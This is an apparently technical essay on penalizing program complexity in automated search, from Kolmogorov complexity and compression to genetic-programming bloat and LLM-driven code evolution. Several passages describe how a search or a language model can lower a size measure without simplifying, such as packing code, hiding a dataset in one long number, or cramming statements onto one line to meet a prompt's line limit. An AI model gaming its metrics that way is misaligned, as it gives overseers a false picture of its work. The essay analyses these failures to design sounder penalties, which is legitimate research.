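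The choice of universal language is fairly harmless for some uses, such as a predictor that weights all programs by their length, because changing the language adds only a bounded number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that no such guarantee exists for AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions with the same kind of weighting, and gives two choices of language that make it misbehave drastically. A predictor sees the right answer after each mistake, but an agent never finds out what would have happened if it had taken an action it avoided. A search that discards programs is arguably more like the agent, since a discarded program has no descendants whose scores could correct the mistake.

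The practical rule is to fix the language and libraries before the search starts, and to keep them where the search can't edit them.

### Nobody can certify the minimum

Upper bounds on the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x are easy to find, because the length of any program that prints x is one. A computer can run all the shorter programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and lower its estimate whenever one of them prints x. The estimate eventually reaches the true value, but nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might print x.

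The proof that no cleverer method exists is based on Berry's paradox. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses the phrase "The smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", which describes that number in 19 syllables. For programs, suppose that code for computing K, together with a loop that tries every string in order, takes 10,000 bits. The loop stops at the first string with a complexity above one million and prints it. Writing the number one million takes 20 bits, so a program of about 10,020 bits has printed a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. A longer method leads to the same contradiction, because the threshold can be raised to match.

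Chaitin turned this into a limit on proof. He calls a program elegant if no shorter program in the same language produces the same output. *The Halting Probability Omega* describes a program P that goes through the proofs in a formal theory until it finds one showing that some program larger than P is elegant. P then runs that program and returns its output. P would then produce the same output as a larger elegant program, which is impossible, so the theory contains no such proof. The argument assumes that only true statements are provable in the theory, as *From Philosophy to Program Size* spells out. P consists of the N-bit theory and a fixed routine of c bits, so nobody can use an N-bit theory to prove that a program of more than N + c bits is elegant.

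A closely related theorem is that no statement of the form "K(x) > L" can be proved once L is above a certain threshold. Coquand (2026), in *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem*, had the language model Claude write all the code for a version of the proof in the proof checker Agda. The code includes an explicit function that converts any proof of such a statement, and therefore any certificate of incompressibility above the threshold, into a proof that 0 = 1.

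A search can prove that a program isn't minimal by finding a shorter one with the same output, but it can't in general establish how much unnecessary code is left. This limit affects programs of ordinary size, because the usual axioms of set theory, together with a program that checks proofs from them, take up far less space than most commercial software. A rule such as "reject any program more than 20% above its minimum length" is therefore unenforceable.

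### Compressed size

Compressing a file gives a computable upper bound on its description length, because the compressed file plus the decompressor is a program that prints the original. If the decompressor is the same for every candidate, the search can leave out its length.

Bergmans, Schrijen and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring source code conciseness across programming languages using compression*, started from 4,954 industrial software systems. They removed comments and white space, joined each system's files in the same language into one archive, and compressed it. The median archive shrank by a factor of 5.9 for Python, 8.1 for Java and 21.0 for COBOL. Much of the extra length of programs in verbose languages is therefore repetition. A search that translated its program from Java to Python would probably reduce the character count much more than the compressed size.

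A program's compressed size depends on the compressor. A zip archive compresses each file separately, so it misses repetition between files. Bergmans and colleagues also rejected gzip and bzip2 because they work in blocks and miss repeats across block boundaries. With such a compressor, a search can lower a large program's compressed size by moving similar functions closer together. This is a mild form of packing, and it might even help a reader.

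A more serious weakness is that compression hides duplication. A good compressor replaces a second copy of a function with a short reference to the first, so duplicating a 200-line function adds almost nothing to the compressed length. Bergmans and colleagues had to remove systems with extreme compression ratios, which typically came from large duplicated files or folders. Merging copies would barely lower this penalty, so a plain line count handles duplication better.

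Compressors also overcount some kinds of data. Most of these tools belong to the Lempel-Ziv family, which is proved optimal only for text from a random source with stable statistics. On such text the compressor approaches the source's entropy, which can be far above the length of the shortest program. *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming*, a 2006 workshop paper by Veldhuizen, gives the example of Champernowne's number, 0.123456789101112…, whose digits a short loop can print. Lempel-Ziv compression is ineffective on these digits because every sequence of digits occurs equally often. Bergmans and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that Lempel-Ziv compression can get as close as possible to the theoretical minimum for any object, given unlimited time and memory.

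In practice, compressors overestimate the description length of pseudo-random numbers. A compressor can't shorten a million bits from a generator with a 64-bit seed much below a million bits, while the generator and its seed might take a few thousand. Under a penalty, this error is less dangerous than an underestimate, because a search can avoid it only by finding the generator and storing that instead. That does shorten the program, although the program then has to compute the numbers every time.

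### Code length under a language model

A language model gives another computable stand-in. It assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability p of the whole text, so its code length is −log₂ p.

Bédard uses a horse race to explain where the logarithm comes from. Eight horses have winning probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each. Someone wants to send the results of many races in as few bits as possible. Codewords of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 6 bits average 2 bits per race, compared with 3 if all the codewords are the same length. Each length is −log₂ of the horse's probability. Kraft's inequality, Σ 2^(−length) ≤ 1, holds for any set of codewords in which none is the beginning of another. For these eight the sum is exactly 1, so shortening one codeword means lengthening another.

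The same trade-off makes packing unattractive. Ordinary source code is fairly predictable, so most tokens take few bits to encode. The packed program in the previous section was a string that used 85 different characters, and a model that can't predict them needs log₂ 85, or about 6.4 bits, for each. Every five characters hold 32 compressed bits, and 5 × 6.4 = 32, so encoding the string takes as many bits as the compressed file it contains. Packing reduces the description length only if the compressor encodes the original program in fewer bits than the language model does, which is unlikely for normal code.

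However, predictable code can add almost nothing to the description length. If a model gives each token of a 100-token block of boilerplate a probability of 99%, the block adds about 1.5 bits. A new formula of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1/64, adds 120 bits. A search could add thousands of tokens of familiar setup code without increasing the description length more than that formula does. Code that the model has memorized, such as a well-known sorting routine, adds little more than the few tokens needed to identify it.

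Under the invariance theorem, the model is part of the language. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* computes its code lengths with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which has about seven billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the parameters hold about 112 billion bits of knowledge about text and code that the score doesn't include. Switching to another model changes the score of every program, so the model has to stay fixed during a search.

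Whether boilerplate should get a short code length depends on the purpose of the penalty. Programmers find familiar code easier to read, so a short code length for boilerplate may suit an auditor who wants readable code, but it doesn't suit one who has to check every line. When the goal is generalization, the danger is memorized test material. If the model saw the benchmark's answers in training, a program that simply lists them could have a very short code length, and the penalty would fail to discourage the kind of program it was meant to exclude.

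Using one model to both write and measure the edits is also a problem, because the model generates edits to which it assigns high probability. The penalty then favours whatever the model tends to write, whether or not it is simple. Scoring with a different model should help somewhat, but models trained on much the same public code probably share many of these tendencies.

### Counting a library once

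When several programs share a library, the natural measure is a two-part code:

L(total) = L(library) + Σ L(program | library).

The sum runs over all the programs, and the bar means "given". L(program | library) is the number of bits needed to describe a program to someone who already has the library. Kolmogorov defined a conditional complexity of this kind as the length of the shortest program that produces x and may read another object y as input. With a language model, as in *Refactoring Codebases*, L(program | library) can be computed by putting the library before the program and adding up the bits for the program's tokens only.

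Suppose a search writes a 3,000-bit library that saves 800 bits in every program that uses it. Whether this is a simplification depends on how many programs there are:

| Programs using the library | Bits saved in the programs | Change in the two-part total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,400 | +600 |
| 4 | 3,200 | −200 |
| 5 | 4,000 | −1,000 |

With five programs, the real saving is 1,000 bits, but it appears to be 4,000 if the library isn't counted. With three, there still appears to be a saving if the library is left out, even though the total code has grown. In the extreme case, the library contains all five programs in full, and each program becomes a single call. The measure that omits the library then falls almost to zero, while the two-part total rises slightly because of the calls.

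Each call also takes more bits to encode when the library is larger. Picking one of 1,024 equally likely functions takes 10 bits, and picking one of a million takes about 20. A line count doesn't reflect this difference, since a call is one line either way.

Veldhuizen shows in *Software Libraries and Their Reuse* that, on average, at most a share 1 − H of a program's code can come from a library, where H is an entropy parameter between 0 and 1 for the problem domain. H is near 0 if people in the domain keep writing similar programs and near 1 if the programs have little in common. If H is 0.4, the limit is 60%. If a search in such a domain shrinks its programs far below 40% of their stand-alone size, the library has probably taken in material specific to those programs. This is only a rough check, because the limit is an average for compiled programs across a whole domain, and Veldhuizen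 says that H can't be calculated from first principles except in toy cases.

The two-part code also helps decide which outside libraries to count. A 3,000-bit library adds 3 bits per program when its length is divided among 1,000 programs that need it anyway, so leaving out a popular public library barely distorts the comparison. A library that only the self-modified program uses should count in full.

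### Shorter programs can be harder to analyse

Even a perfect measure of length can discourage the use of programming languages that guarantee every program halts. Such a language might, for example, require every loop to fix its number of repetitions before it starts. A general language also allows loops that run until some condition is met, which may never happen. In a 1967 paper on the size of machines, Manuel Blum proved that the restriction can make programs longer by any computable factor. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, there is a general program p that has equivalents in the restricted language, all of them longer than f(|p|), where |p| is the length of p.

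Veldhuizen gives the example of regular expressions, a restricted notation for text patterns. For some patterns, a regular expression needs 10^100 times as many characters as a C program.

A short argument shows how such gaps arise. Let q₁, q₂, …, q_m be all the restricted programs of at most B bits, and define a new function d by

d(i) = q_i(i) + 1 for i up to m, and d(i) = 0 for larger i.

The function d differs from every q_i at input i, so no restricted program of B bits or fewer computes it. The restricted language can still express d as a table of m answers. A program in a general language only has to find the i-th restricted program, run it on i and add 1. It needs an interpreter of fixed length and the number B, which takes only a few characters to write if B is 10^100. The general program always halts because each q_i does, but that guarantee comes from an argument about the restricted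 language, not from the program's own text.

Coquand describes the same effect in terms of running time. Program size and running time are independent, so a program proved to halt by an outside argument can be arbitrarily shorter than one that has to certify its own halting.

A length penalty can therefore push a search toward programs with fewer guarantees. A loop that tries at most 100 times needs a few more tokens than one that tries until it succeeds. If both pass the tests, the penalty favours the second, which might run forever on an input the tests don't include. Restoring a guarantee can be much harder than dropping it. Veldhuizen proves that rewriting a program into a language that guarantees some property, in steps that preserve the program's behaviour, is at least as hard as proving that the program has the property. He adds that the rewritten program may be as long as the proof.

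These are worst cases, and some restrictions increase size less. *Descriptional Complexity of Finite Automata* (2023) covers conversions to finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. Converting a deterministic machine that also has a stack increases the size at most triple-exponentially. For general context-free grammars, no computable function bounds the growth. Veldhuizen thinks the practical loss depends on the problem domain, and the programs in these proofs are artificial. The pressure on a search comes from small, everyday differences like the retry loop.

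Code that is easier for a tool to analyse can be harder for people to read. Veldhuizen gives a regular expression for strings with an even number of b's and an odd number of a's. It is long and full of nested brackets and stars, whereas a general program for the same task needs only two counters and is easy to understand. But a tool can check whether two regular expressions match the same strings, and it can't do that for general programs.

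The simplest remedy is to choose the permitted language first and penalize length only within it, so that the search can't improve its score by leaving that language. Another is to require a proof that each program halts and to count the proof's length too, so that the penalty still covers a guarantee moved out of the program. Measures that include running time address a different part of the problem. Levin's, for example, adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length.

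### One parameter can hold a whole dataset

Parameter counts have a simpler flaw, which is that they ignore how many digits each parameter has. A single number θ can store 1,000 yes-or-no labels, written as 1s and 0s after a binary point. A model can recover label k by computing 2^k θ, rounding down, and checking whether the result is odd. With the four labels 1, 0, 1, 1, θ is 0.1011 in binary, or 0.6875. For label 3, the model computes 8 × 0.6875 = 5.5 and rounds down to 5, which is odd, so the label is 1. The model has one parameter and fits every label, even if the labels are random.

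Steven Piantadosi (2018), in *One parameter is always enough*, and Laurent Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, do this with a smooth formula that looks like something a person might fit to data:

f(x) = sin²(2^(rx) · arcsin √θ).

If an angle is written in binary as a fraction of π, doubling it moves its digits one place to the left. Adding a whole multiple of π to the angle doesn't change sin², so each step in x drops the first r digits, and the next r digits determine the output to within π/2^r. With r = 10, the error is at most about 0.003, and 1,000 data points need a θ with about 10,000 binary digits.

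The formula doesn't generalize from the data, because its prediction for point 1,001 depends on digits that the first 1,000 points left undetermined. Floating-point precision also limits the trick in ordinary software. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so it can hold about 53 labels, and 1,000 labels would need 19 such numbers.

Python's integers have no such limit. A search could find a program that stores all 1,000 labels in one integer of about 300 decimal digits and extracts them with a short expression. The integer is one parameter, one lexical token and one node of the syntax tree, like the string with the fee table.

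A common correction doesn't solve this. Statisticians often count each parameter they estimate from n data points as ½ log₂ n bits, because the uncertainty of an ordinary estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and any further digits are mostly noise. With 1,000 points, this comes to about 5 bits. But in the one-parameter model, the thousandth digit matters as much as the first, and the formula counts about 5 bits for a number that holds 1,000.

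Penalizing the total number of digits in the parameters works. There are 2^1000 possible lists of 1,000 binary labels, so no code can describe every list in fewer than 1,000 bits, whether it uses one parameter or a thousand. Compressed size and language-model code length count these digits automatically if the parameter values appear in the source text.

### Shared and low-precision weights

Both of the usual ways to get around a parameter count in neural networks are legitimate engineering techniques. One is weight sharing, in which several parts of a network use the same parameters. If a network has 12 layers with 10 million parameters each, reusing a single layer in all 12 positions cuts the count from 120 million to 10 million, but each input still passes through 12 layers and takes as many operations as before. The file is smaller and the network has a shorter description, so a penalty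 on description length should reward the change, but a penalty meant to save computing time should not.

Parameter counts also ignore precision. A network with 100 million parameters at 16 bits each takes 200 megabytes, and one with 300 million at 4 bits takes 150. A parameter penalty favours the first, and a penalty on bits favours the second. A parameter penalty does not reward low precision, and a search that can choose a number format with more digits can add capacity without increasing the penalty.

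*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) warns that parameter counts, operation counts and measured speed can rank the same models differently. Models with shared layers look efficient only by parameter count. Mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token, look inefficient by parameter count but efficient by operation count.

Later work has tried to measure how much information a parameter holds. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a part of *Physics of Language Models* on knowledge capacity, estimated that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even when the parameters are rounded to 8 bits. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the memorization of random strings and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised their estimate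 only from 3.51 to 3.83. The two figures differ partly because they measure different things, but both are well below the number of bits used to store each parameter.

So a count of stored bits is still only an upper bound. It stops a search from hiding a dataset in one long number, and it treats shared weights fairly if it includes the code that specifies where to reuse them. But a search can halve the count by rounding 32-bit parameters to 16 bits, often with hardly any change in the network's behavior. This is packing again, and it saves storage without making the network simpler.

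Weights generated by a formula are the hardest case to judge. A program can generate a billion pseudo-random weights from a 64-bit seed and train only a small layer on top. Its true description length is tiny, because the description needs only the seed, the generator and the small layer. Compressing the full weight file would still leave billions of bits, and the parameter count depends on whether it includes the untrained weights. Whichever figure the penalty uses, the network needs all billion weights every time it runs.

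## Experiments with evolved programs under size penalties

People have penalized the size of evolved programs since the 1990s, mostly in genetic programming, where a program is usually a tree. Each inner node is an operation, and each leaf is an input or a constant, so the formula x·x + 3 is a tree of five nodes with the plus sign at the root. A run starts with hundreds or thousands of random trees and measures the fitness of each on a set of test cases. To choose a parent, the search draws a few trees at random and takes the fittest, a procedure called a tournament. Crossover then replaces a random branch of one parent with a random branch from another. Mutation changes a node or grows a new branch. The offspring replace some or all of the old population, and the cycle repeats, often for 50 generations or more.

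### Why trees bloat

Much of the growth consists of introns, which are pieces of code with no effect on the program's answers. Nordin and Banzhaf, in *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, a paper from 1995, give examples such as a double negation, adding x − x, and a branch that runs only if 2 is less than 1. They argue that selection keeps introns because crossover usually harms a program when it hits working code and does nothing when it hits an intron. A program padded with introns is therefore more likely to pass on its behaviour intact. In their formula, a program's share P of the population changes from one generation to the next as

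P(t+1) ≈ P(t) · (f / f̄) · (1 − p_c · p_d · C_e / C_a),

where f is the program's fitness, f̄ is the population's average fitness, p_c is the probability of crossover, and p_d is the probability that crossover in working code does damage. C_a is the program's absolute length, and C_e is its effective length, which leaves out the introns.

Suppose p_c is 0.9, p_d is 0.8, and 50 of a program's 100 nodes do something. The last factor is then 1 − 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.64. Adding 100 intron nodes raises it to 0.82, so the padded program leaves 28% more copies than the original, even though both have the same fitness.

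The formula also rewards shorter working code, sometimes too much. If the original program loses a 20-node working block that contributed 5% of its fitness, the factor rises to 1 − 0.72 × 30/80 = 0.73. Its fitness times this factor is 0.95 × 0.73 ≈ 0.69 of the original fitness, compared with 0.64 before, so the worse program spreads faster even without a size penalty.

Removal bias is another explanation. When crossover removes a branch from inside an intron, that branch can't be larger than the intron, but its replacement can be any size. Unharmed offspring therefore tend to lose small branches and gain average-sized ones. Terence Soule and Robert Heckendorn tested both ideas in *An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming* (2002). Adding single-node mutations, which increase the risk of damage, made programs grow more, as the protection argument predicts. As removal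 bias requires, crossover harmed fitness more when it removed a larger branch, while the size of the added branch mattered much less.

A later theory needs no introns at all. Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, showed that subtree crossover pushes a population towards a particular distribution of sizes. If every operation takes two inputs, the share of trees with n operations is

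Pr(n) = (1 − 2p) · C(2n+1, n) · (1 − p)^(n+1) · pⁿ,

where C(2n+1, n) is a binomial coefficient and p is a constant that depends on the average size. With p = 0.4, the average tree has 14 operations, but 12% of trees are a single leaf and another 16% have only one or two operations. Trees that small can rarely solve anything. Selection removes them, which raises the average size, and crossover then produces a fresh supply of tiny trees around the new average.

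This is the crossover bias theory. Poli, McPhee and Vanneschi (2008) point out in *The impact of population size on code growth in GP* that the theory assumes a population large enough to include all the relevant program sizes and doesn't explain why short programs are unfit.

### Measuring length without the introns

Nordin and Banzhaf also measured effective length in an experiment. Their programs were lists of 32-bit instructions for a simple machine that could add, subtract and multiply, and the task was to reproduce ten input-output pairs from a polynomial with large constants. They replaced each instruction in turn with one that does nothing. If the program still gave the same ten answers, they counted the instruction as an intron.

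For the first few generations, fitness improved quickly and length changed little. Once the improvement slowed, effective length fell. Absolute length then began to grow exponentially, while effective length stayed small and fitness kept improving. A node count would have greatly overstated the complexity of the working code.

The replacement test can count useless instructions as working code and needed ones as introns. Two instructions that cancel each other, such as adding 1 and then subtracting 1, both count as working code because removing either one alone changes the answer. Two identical assignments both count as introns, although the program needs one of them. Nordin and Banzhaf discuss only the first kind of error and found it rare after the early generations.

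A constant, moderate penalty on absolute length removed the introns completely after some generations, but the search no longer reached the best solution. The formula suggests that a penalty large enough to remove padding can also remove useful code. If the program in the example has a fitness of 10, its first 100 nodes of padding give it an advantage of 10 × (0.82 − 0.64) = 1.8 points. A penalty has to exceed 0.018 points per node to outweigh that advantage. At that weight, the penalty on a useful 20-node block is 0.36 points, so the search rejects the block if it adds only 0.3 to fitness. Nordin and Banzhaf say that a smaller weight would have allowed some padding but stopped the exponential growth. They recommend varying the penalty during a run, for instance by raising it towards the end.

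Some introns have no effect on the test cases but change the output on other inputs. Nordin and Banzhaf give a program that returns x·x if x is less than 4 and 0 otherwise. It is correct on the test inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, but wrong from 4 up. A size penalty would favour removing the condition and the zero branch, which would also make the program correct. However, deleting code that the tests never exercise could just as easily remove a safeguard for rare inputs, and the size count would fall by the same amount.

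### Rules for applying the penalty

*Alternative Bloat Control Methods* (Panait and Luke, 2004) describes a problem that a fixed penalty weight causes late in a run. Suppose the weight is 0.01 per node and two programs have 50 and 150 nodes, so their penalties differ by one point. Early on, when fitness values range from 20 to 60, one point hardly matters. Once most programs score between 95.0 and 95.4, size alone decides which of the two wins. A constant weight therefore affects selection more as the search converges.

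Tie-breaking by size avoids this, but ties rarely occur in symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits data. Panait and Luke describe a fix that sorts programs into buckets by fitness and compares sizes within a bucket. The number of buckets then controls how strongly size counts against a program, as the penalty weight does.

A double tournament also compares programs on fitness and size separately. The smaller program usually wins each of several small initial tournaments. The winners then compete in a final, which the fittest program wins.

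Depth limits are the oldest and most common method. The traditional limit is 17 levels, and the search replaces any deeper child with a parent. This limits size only loosely, since a tree with two branches at every node can hold 131,071 nodes in 17 levels. When Nordin and Banzhaf severely restricted maximum program length, the search sometimes converged faster but often failed to find the best solution. Once programs could no longer add introns, the only protection left was to lose working code.

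Selecting programs for small size and high fitness as separate objectives had mixed results in the work Panait and Luke reviewed. Programs tended to cluster at the two ends of the trade-off curve, and those at one end were tiny and did almost nothing.

Panait and Luke tested three alternatives. The first selects programs on both fitness and size but decides some comparisons on fitness alone, which biases selection towards fitness. The second, the waiting room, holds each new program in a queue for a time that depends on its size, so small programs start breeding sooner. The third, death by size, chooses which programs breed by their fitness and which to remove by their size.

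They ran populations of 1,000 for 50 generations on four standard problems: steering an artificial ant along a trail of food, symbolic regression, a circuit that uses three address bits to pick one of eight data bits, and a check for whether an even number of five bits are on. They combined each method with the usual depth limit and compared the results with those from the depth limit alone. A method counted as better if its trees were significantly smaller and its fitness was not significantly worse. The first two methods had settings that worked on all four problems, but death by size did not. The same researchers' larger study, *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming* (2006), combined nine methods with depth limits and found that the combinations generally worked better than either the method or the limit alone.

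Their criterion suits someone who wants smaller programs without losing fitness. Meeting it doesn't show that the programs are simpler in any other sense, and "not significantly worse" is easier to meet with fewer runs.

### When the search collapses

Nordin and Banzhaf mention in passing that a very strong penalty can make the population collapse into short fragments. Two-objective selection can cause the same collapse without any penalty weight. Bosman (2022) and others studied NSGA-II, the most widely used algorithm of this type, in symbolic regression. In early generations, very simple formulas copied themselves until they took up most of the population. The researchers traced this to a lack of evolvability, meaning that these formulas rarely have better offspring. A one-node formula still stays on the trade-off curve and keeps breeding, because no formula is smaller.

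The largest recent comparison is *Guiding Multi-Objective Genetic Programming with Description Length Improves Symbolic Regression Solutions*, by Kronberger, de França and colleagues (2026). They ran symbolic regression 100 times on each of 34 datasets or dataset variants, with 1,000 formulas per generation. Their description length is the sum of the misfit to the data, the bits needed to encode the formula's structure, and the bits needed to encode its constants at the precision the data require.

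The experiments used description length in three ways. In the first, the search had two objectives, error and node count, and description length was used only to pick one formula from the resulting trade-off curve. In the second, the complexity part of description length replaced node count as an objective. In the third, description length was the only score, the sum of each formula's misfit and complexity.

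The third way and the other single-score versions lost to the first in 62% to 80% of match-ups on new data, according to a statistical model of the results. The runs that included a penalty on structure quickly lost their diversity and settled on short formulas that fitted poorly. The penalty isn't the only difference, because the two-objective algorithm also does more to preserve variety. But the single-score version that came closest to the two-objective search used a penalty that didn't depend on structure and so allowed longer formulas, although it overfitted on several datasets.

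The comparison between the first two ways is probably more useful to anyone choosing a penalty. Making description length an objective did lower it, with an estimated 89% chance of a lower value than when the search used node count. However, the error on new data, which lowering description length was meant to reduce, was practically the same, with a win probability of 50.2%. The experiment doesn't show how the search lowered description length without reducing error, but someone looking only at description length would have seen clear progress.

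When overfitting isn't a problem, a penalty can reduce accuracy. On data from a chemical distillation tower with over 3,000 training examples, the weakest penalty gave a median R² of 0.958 on the test set, and description length gave 0.935.

### Short formulas that aren't simple

Sambo, Azad and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Simple and Accurate Symbolic Regression Models via Asynchronous Parallel Computing*, contrast 9x + 6x + 3x + 2x + x with sin(x). The first has 17 nodes, and its graph is a straight line. The second has only two nodes, but its graph is curved and a computer has to approximate it with a series. The example slightly overstates the weakness of node counts, since a size penalty would also reward shortening the first formula to 21x. But 21x has three nodes, so the penalty would still favor sin(x). Node counts also don't reflect the values of constants, so sin(9x) and sin(2x)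 have the same size even though sin(9x) fluctuates much more.

Kronberger and colleagues provide good evidence that evolved formulas exploit gaps like these. They compared the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard statistical rule that penalizes only the number of fitted parameters, with a version that also penalizes structure. A formula can add a sine, a logarithm or another input variable without adding a parameter, so any such addition that reduces the error improves the standard BIC score. The table gives the median R² on new data, where 1 is a perfect fit and a value below 0 is worse than always predicting the average.

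| Dataset | BIC (parameters only) | BIC with structure penalty | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| RatPol2d | −0.40 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Friedman-1, 100 examples | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Friedman-2, noise level 4.8 | −1.63 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Friedman-1, 1,000 examples | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The candidates were the same in each row, and only the selection rule differed. Without a penalty on structure, the rule picked longer formulas that fitted noise, mainly when data were scarce or noisy. With 1,000 examples, the difference between the rules disappeared.

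Programs can in principle hide information in the digits of constants, but this doesn't seem to have mattered here. The penalty in the second column is the same for every constant, while the penalty in the third is larger for constants that need high precision. The results in the two columns were practically equivalent across all the datasets. One likely reason is that the search tuned its constants by following the slope of the error, which helps little when each further digit stores something unrelated. A language model that writes constants directly into code doesn't have this limitation.

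Researchers have proposed several complexity measures other than size. Vladislavleva, Smits and den Hertog (2009), in *Order of nonlinearity as a complexity measure*, approximate each formula with polynomials and take the lowest degree that fits well enough. A straight line has order 1, and a rapidly oscillating sine has a high order. Because the measure depends on the formula's behaviour, packing can't lower it. However, it doesn't measure readability, since a straight line written with 500 nodes still has order 1. Sambo and colleagues report that it gave better results on new data than size control did, and that the original study also alternated between it and size to limit both. But it is slow to compute and works only on twice-differentiable formulas. They also review a substitute based on slopes that is faster to compute, but lowering it did not reliably reduce overfitting.

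Visitation length takes less computation. It adds up the sizes of all the branches in a tree, including the whole tree, so it penalizes deep nesting. Six functions nested around one variable make seven nodes with a visitation length of 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28. The sum (a + b) + (c + d) also has seven nodes, but its visitation length is 17. Written as ((a + b) + c) + d, the same sum scores 19, so a search can lower the score by two just by moving brackets. Visitation length also counts a sine the same as a minus sign. *Complexity Measures for Multi-objective Symbolic Regression* (2021) objects that such measures contain no information except the tree's shape.

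That paper instead proposes a recursive measure that works upwards from the leaves and treats each type of function differently. Under one such set of rules, a constant scores 1 and a variable scores 2. A sum scores the total of its parts' scores, and a product scores one more than the product of its parts' scores. A square scores the square of its argument's score, a square root scores the cube of it, and a sine or exponential scores 2 raised to the power of it. The formula 7x² + 3x + 5 then scores 9, while e^(sin √x) scores 2^256, although the first has ten nodes and the second has four.

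Somebody has to assign each function a complexity score, which is manageable for a dozen mathematical functions but difficult for Python, where a program can call thousands of library functions. A program can hide complexity in any function whose score is too low. The right scores also depend on the reader's task. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Beyond Size-Based Metrics*, argue that term counts and tree depth often miss how hard a formula is to analyse, and they propose a measure for one task, working out what happens to the output when one input changes.

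### Evaluation time instead of size

Sambo and colleagues measured a formula's complexity by the time it takes to run on the data, which reflects both its size and its content. They generated random formulas of 10 to 300 nodes from different sets of functions, and those containing only sines and cosines took the longest at any given size. A formula of additions and subtractions could have more than twice as many nodes as one of these and run in the same time.

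Their method evaluates up to 50 new formulas in parallel, without subtracting anything from their scores. Each formula can enter the population as soon as its evaluation finishes, if it is fitter than the worst of five randomly chosen members. Fast formulas therefore start breeding earlier, but a slow formula that is more accurate still gets in.

They compared this race with ordinary genetic programming and with a version that controlled size through double tournaments. The comparison used six regression problems and 50 runs of each method, with 35,000 evaluations per run. On new data, the race produced significantly more accurate populations than either alternative on all six problems. Its formulas were smaller than the ordinary search's on five problems and larger than the size-controlled search's on all six. It also learned faster. On one problem, it needed about 10,700 evaluations to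 match the ordinary search's average training accuracy, while the size-controlled search needed about 19,800.

The trade-off between fitness and size varied greatly between problems. On the energy-efficiency data, the race's best formula had 69% higher test fitness than the best size-controlled one and was 41% larger. On an artificial problem with two variables, it had only 1.7% higher test fitness and was almost eight times as large, so anyone who had to read it would prefer the size-controlled one.

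These results don't prove that time is a better measure than size, because the race also applies its pressure unusually gently. Sambo and colleagues partly checked this by applying four standard size-control methods to evaluation time. All four produced less accurate populations than the race on all six problems, so much of the benefit probably comes from the race itself. The missing comparison is a race based on size. Panait and Luke's waiting room is close to one, since it delays each program according to its node count. Running it and the time-based race on the same problems would help separate the effect of the measure from the effect of the rule that applies it. Panait and Luke had also tried letting separate populations evolve at their own speed, so that small programs would spread faster, but couldn't get small enough programs.

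Measured time also varies between runs of the same formula. Sambo and colleagues stopped background services, fixed the processor's speed and gave the experiment priority to make a single measurement reliable enough. General programs have many more ways to manipulate a clock than formulas, which have few.

### Language models as the source of edits

Some causes of bloat depend on blind crossover, and language models don't edit that way. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the model reads one or more parent programs, reasons about the algorithm and writes a deliberate change. An intron offers little protection against an editor that can recognize working code. This may partly explain why the mathematical programs in Pelleriti and colleagues' study grew by a median of only a third, while Nordin and Banzhaf saw exponential growth.

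Language-model edits tend to repeat program structures. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models repeatedly mutate programs in a small special-purpose language, with no selection. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a structure that had already appeared. Most of the variation came from swapping values at the leaves of the program tree. Random subtree mutation did not converge like this. Swapping one constant for another leaves the node count unchanged, so a size penalty doesn't affect most edits of this type. Selection might change the pattern.

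FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, groups programs that have the same scores on every test and favors shorter ones when it picks an example from a group to show the language model. In the published code, a program's probability of being picked is proportional to e^(−d), where d is the number of characters by which it exceeds the shortest program in its group, divided by the length of the longest. Since d is always below 1, the longest program is still picked at least 37% as often as the shortest. This preference is much weaker than a penalty on the score, and length never lowers a program's score.

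*LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) controls program size more strongly. Its language model writes selection operators, the rules that decide which formulas become parents in symbolic regression. The prompt sets a maximum number of lines, excluding blank lines and comments. Programs sometimes exceed this limit, so the system also compares them on fitness and line count when choosing which survive. A program is most likely to be removed if another with very similar code has better fitness and fewer lines.

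Telling the model about the limit changes how evasion can happen. In classical genetic programming, a denser program has to appear by chance before selection can favour it. A language model told to stay under 30 lines can put several statements on one line at its first attempt. This satisfies the prompt, just as a simpler algorithm would.

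## Experiments with coding agents steered by complexity measures

A language model that can see a complexity limit can write code just to meet it, so experiments with coding agents have to check how the agent lowered the measure as well as by how much. Some experiments use the measure to choose among finished rewrites, some report it to the agent while it works, and some train the model on shortened code beforehand.

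### Choosing among rewrites

Librarian, the method in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, rewrites a collection of related programs around a shared library. The main experiment used collections of 30 solutions to programming-contest problems. Librarian splits each collection into groups of three, and OpenAI's o4-mini writes eight candidate rewrites of each group, drawing on library functions from earlier groups. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct then scores every candidate by its two-part description length, which counts the library as well as the programs. If any program passes fewer tests than before, the candidate's score is infinite, so it is rejected however short it is. If all eight candidates fail this check, Librarian keeps the original programs.

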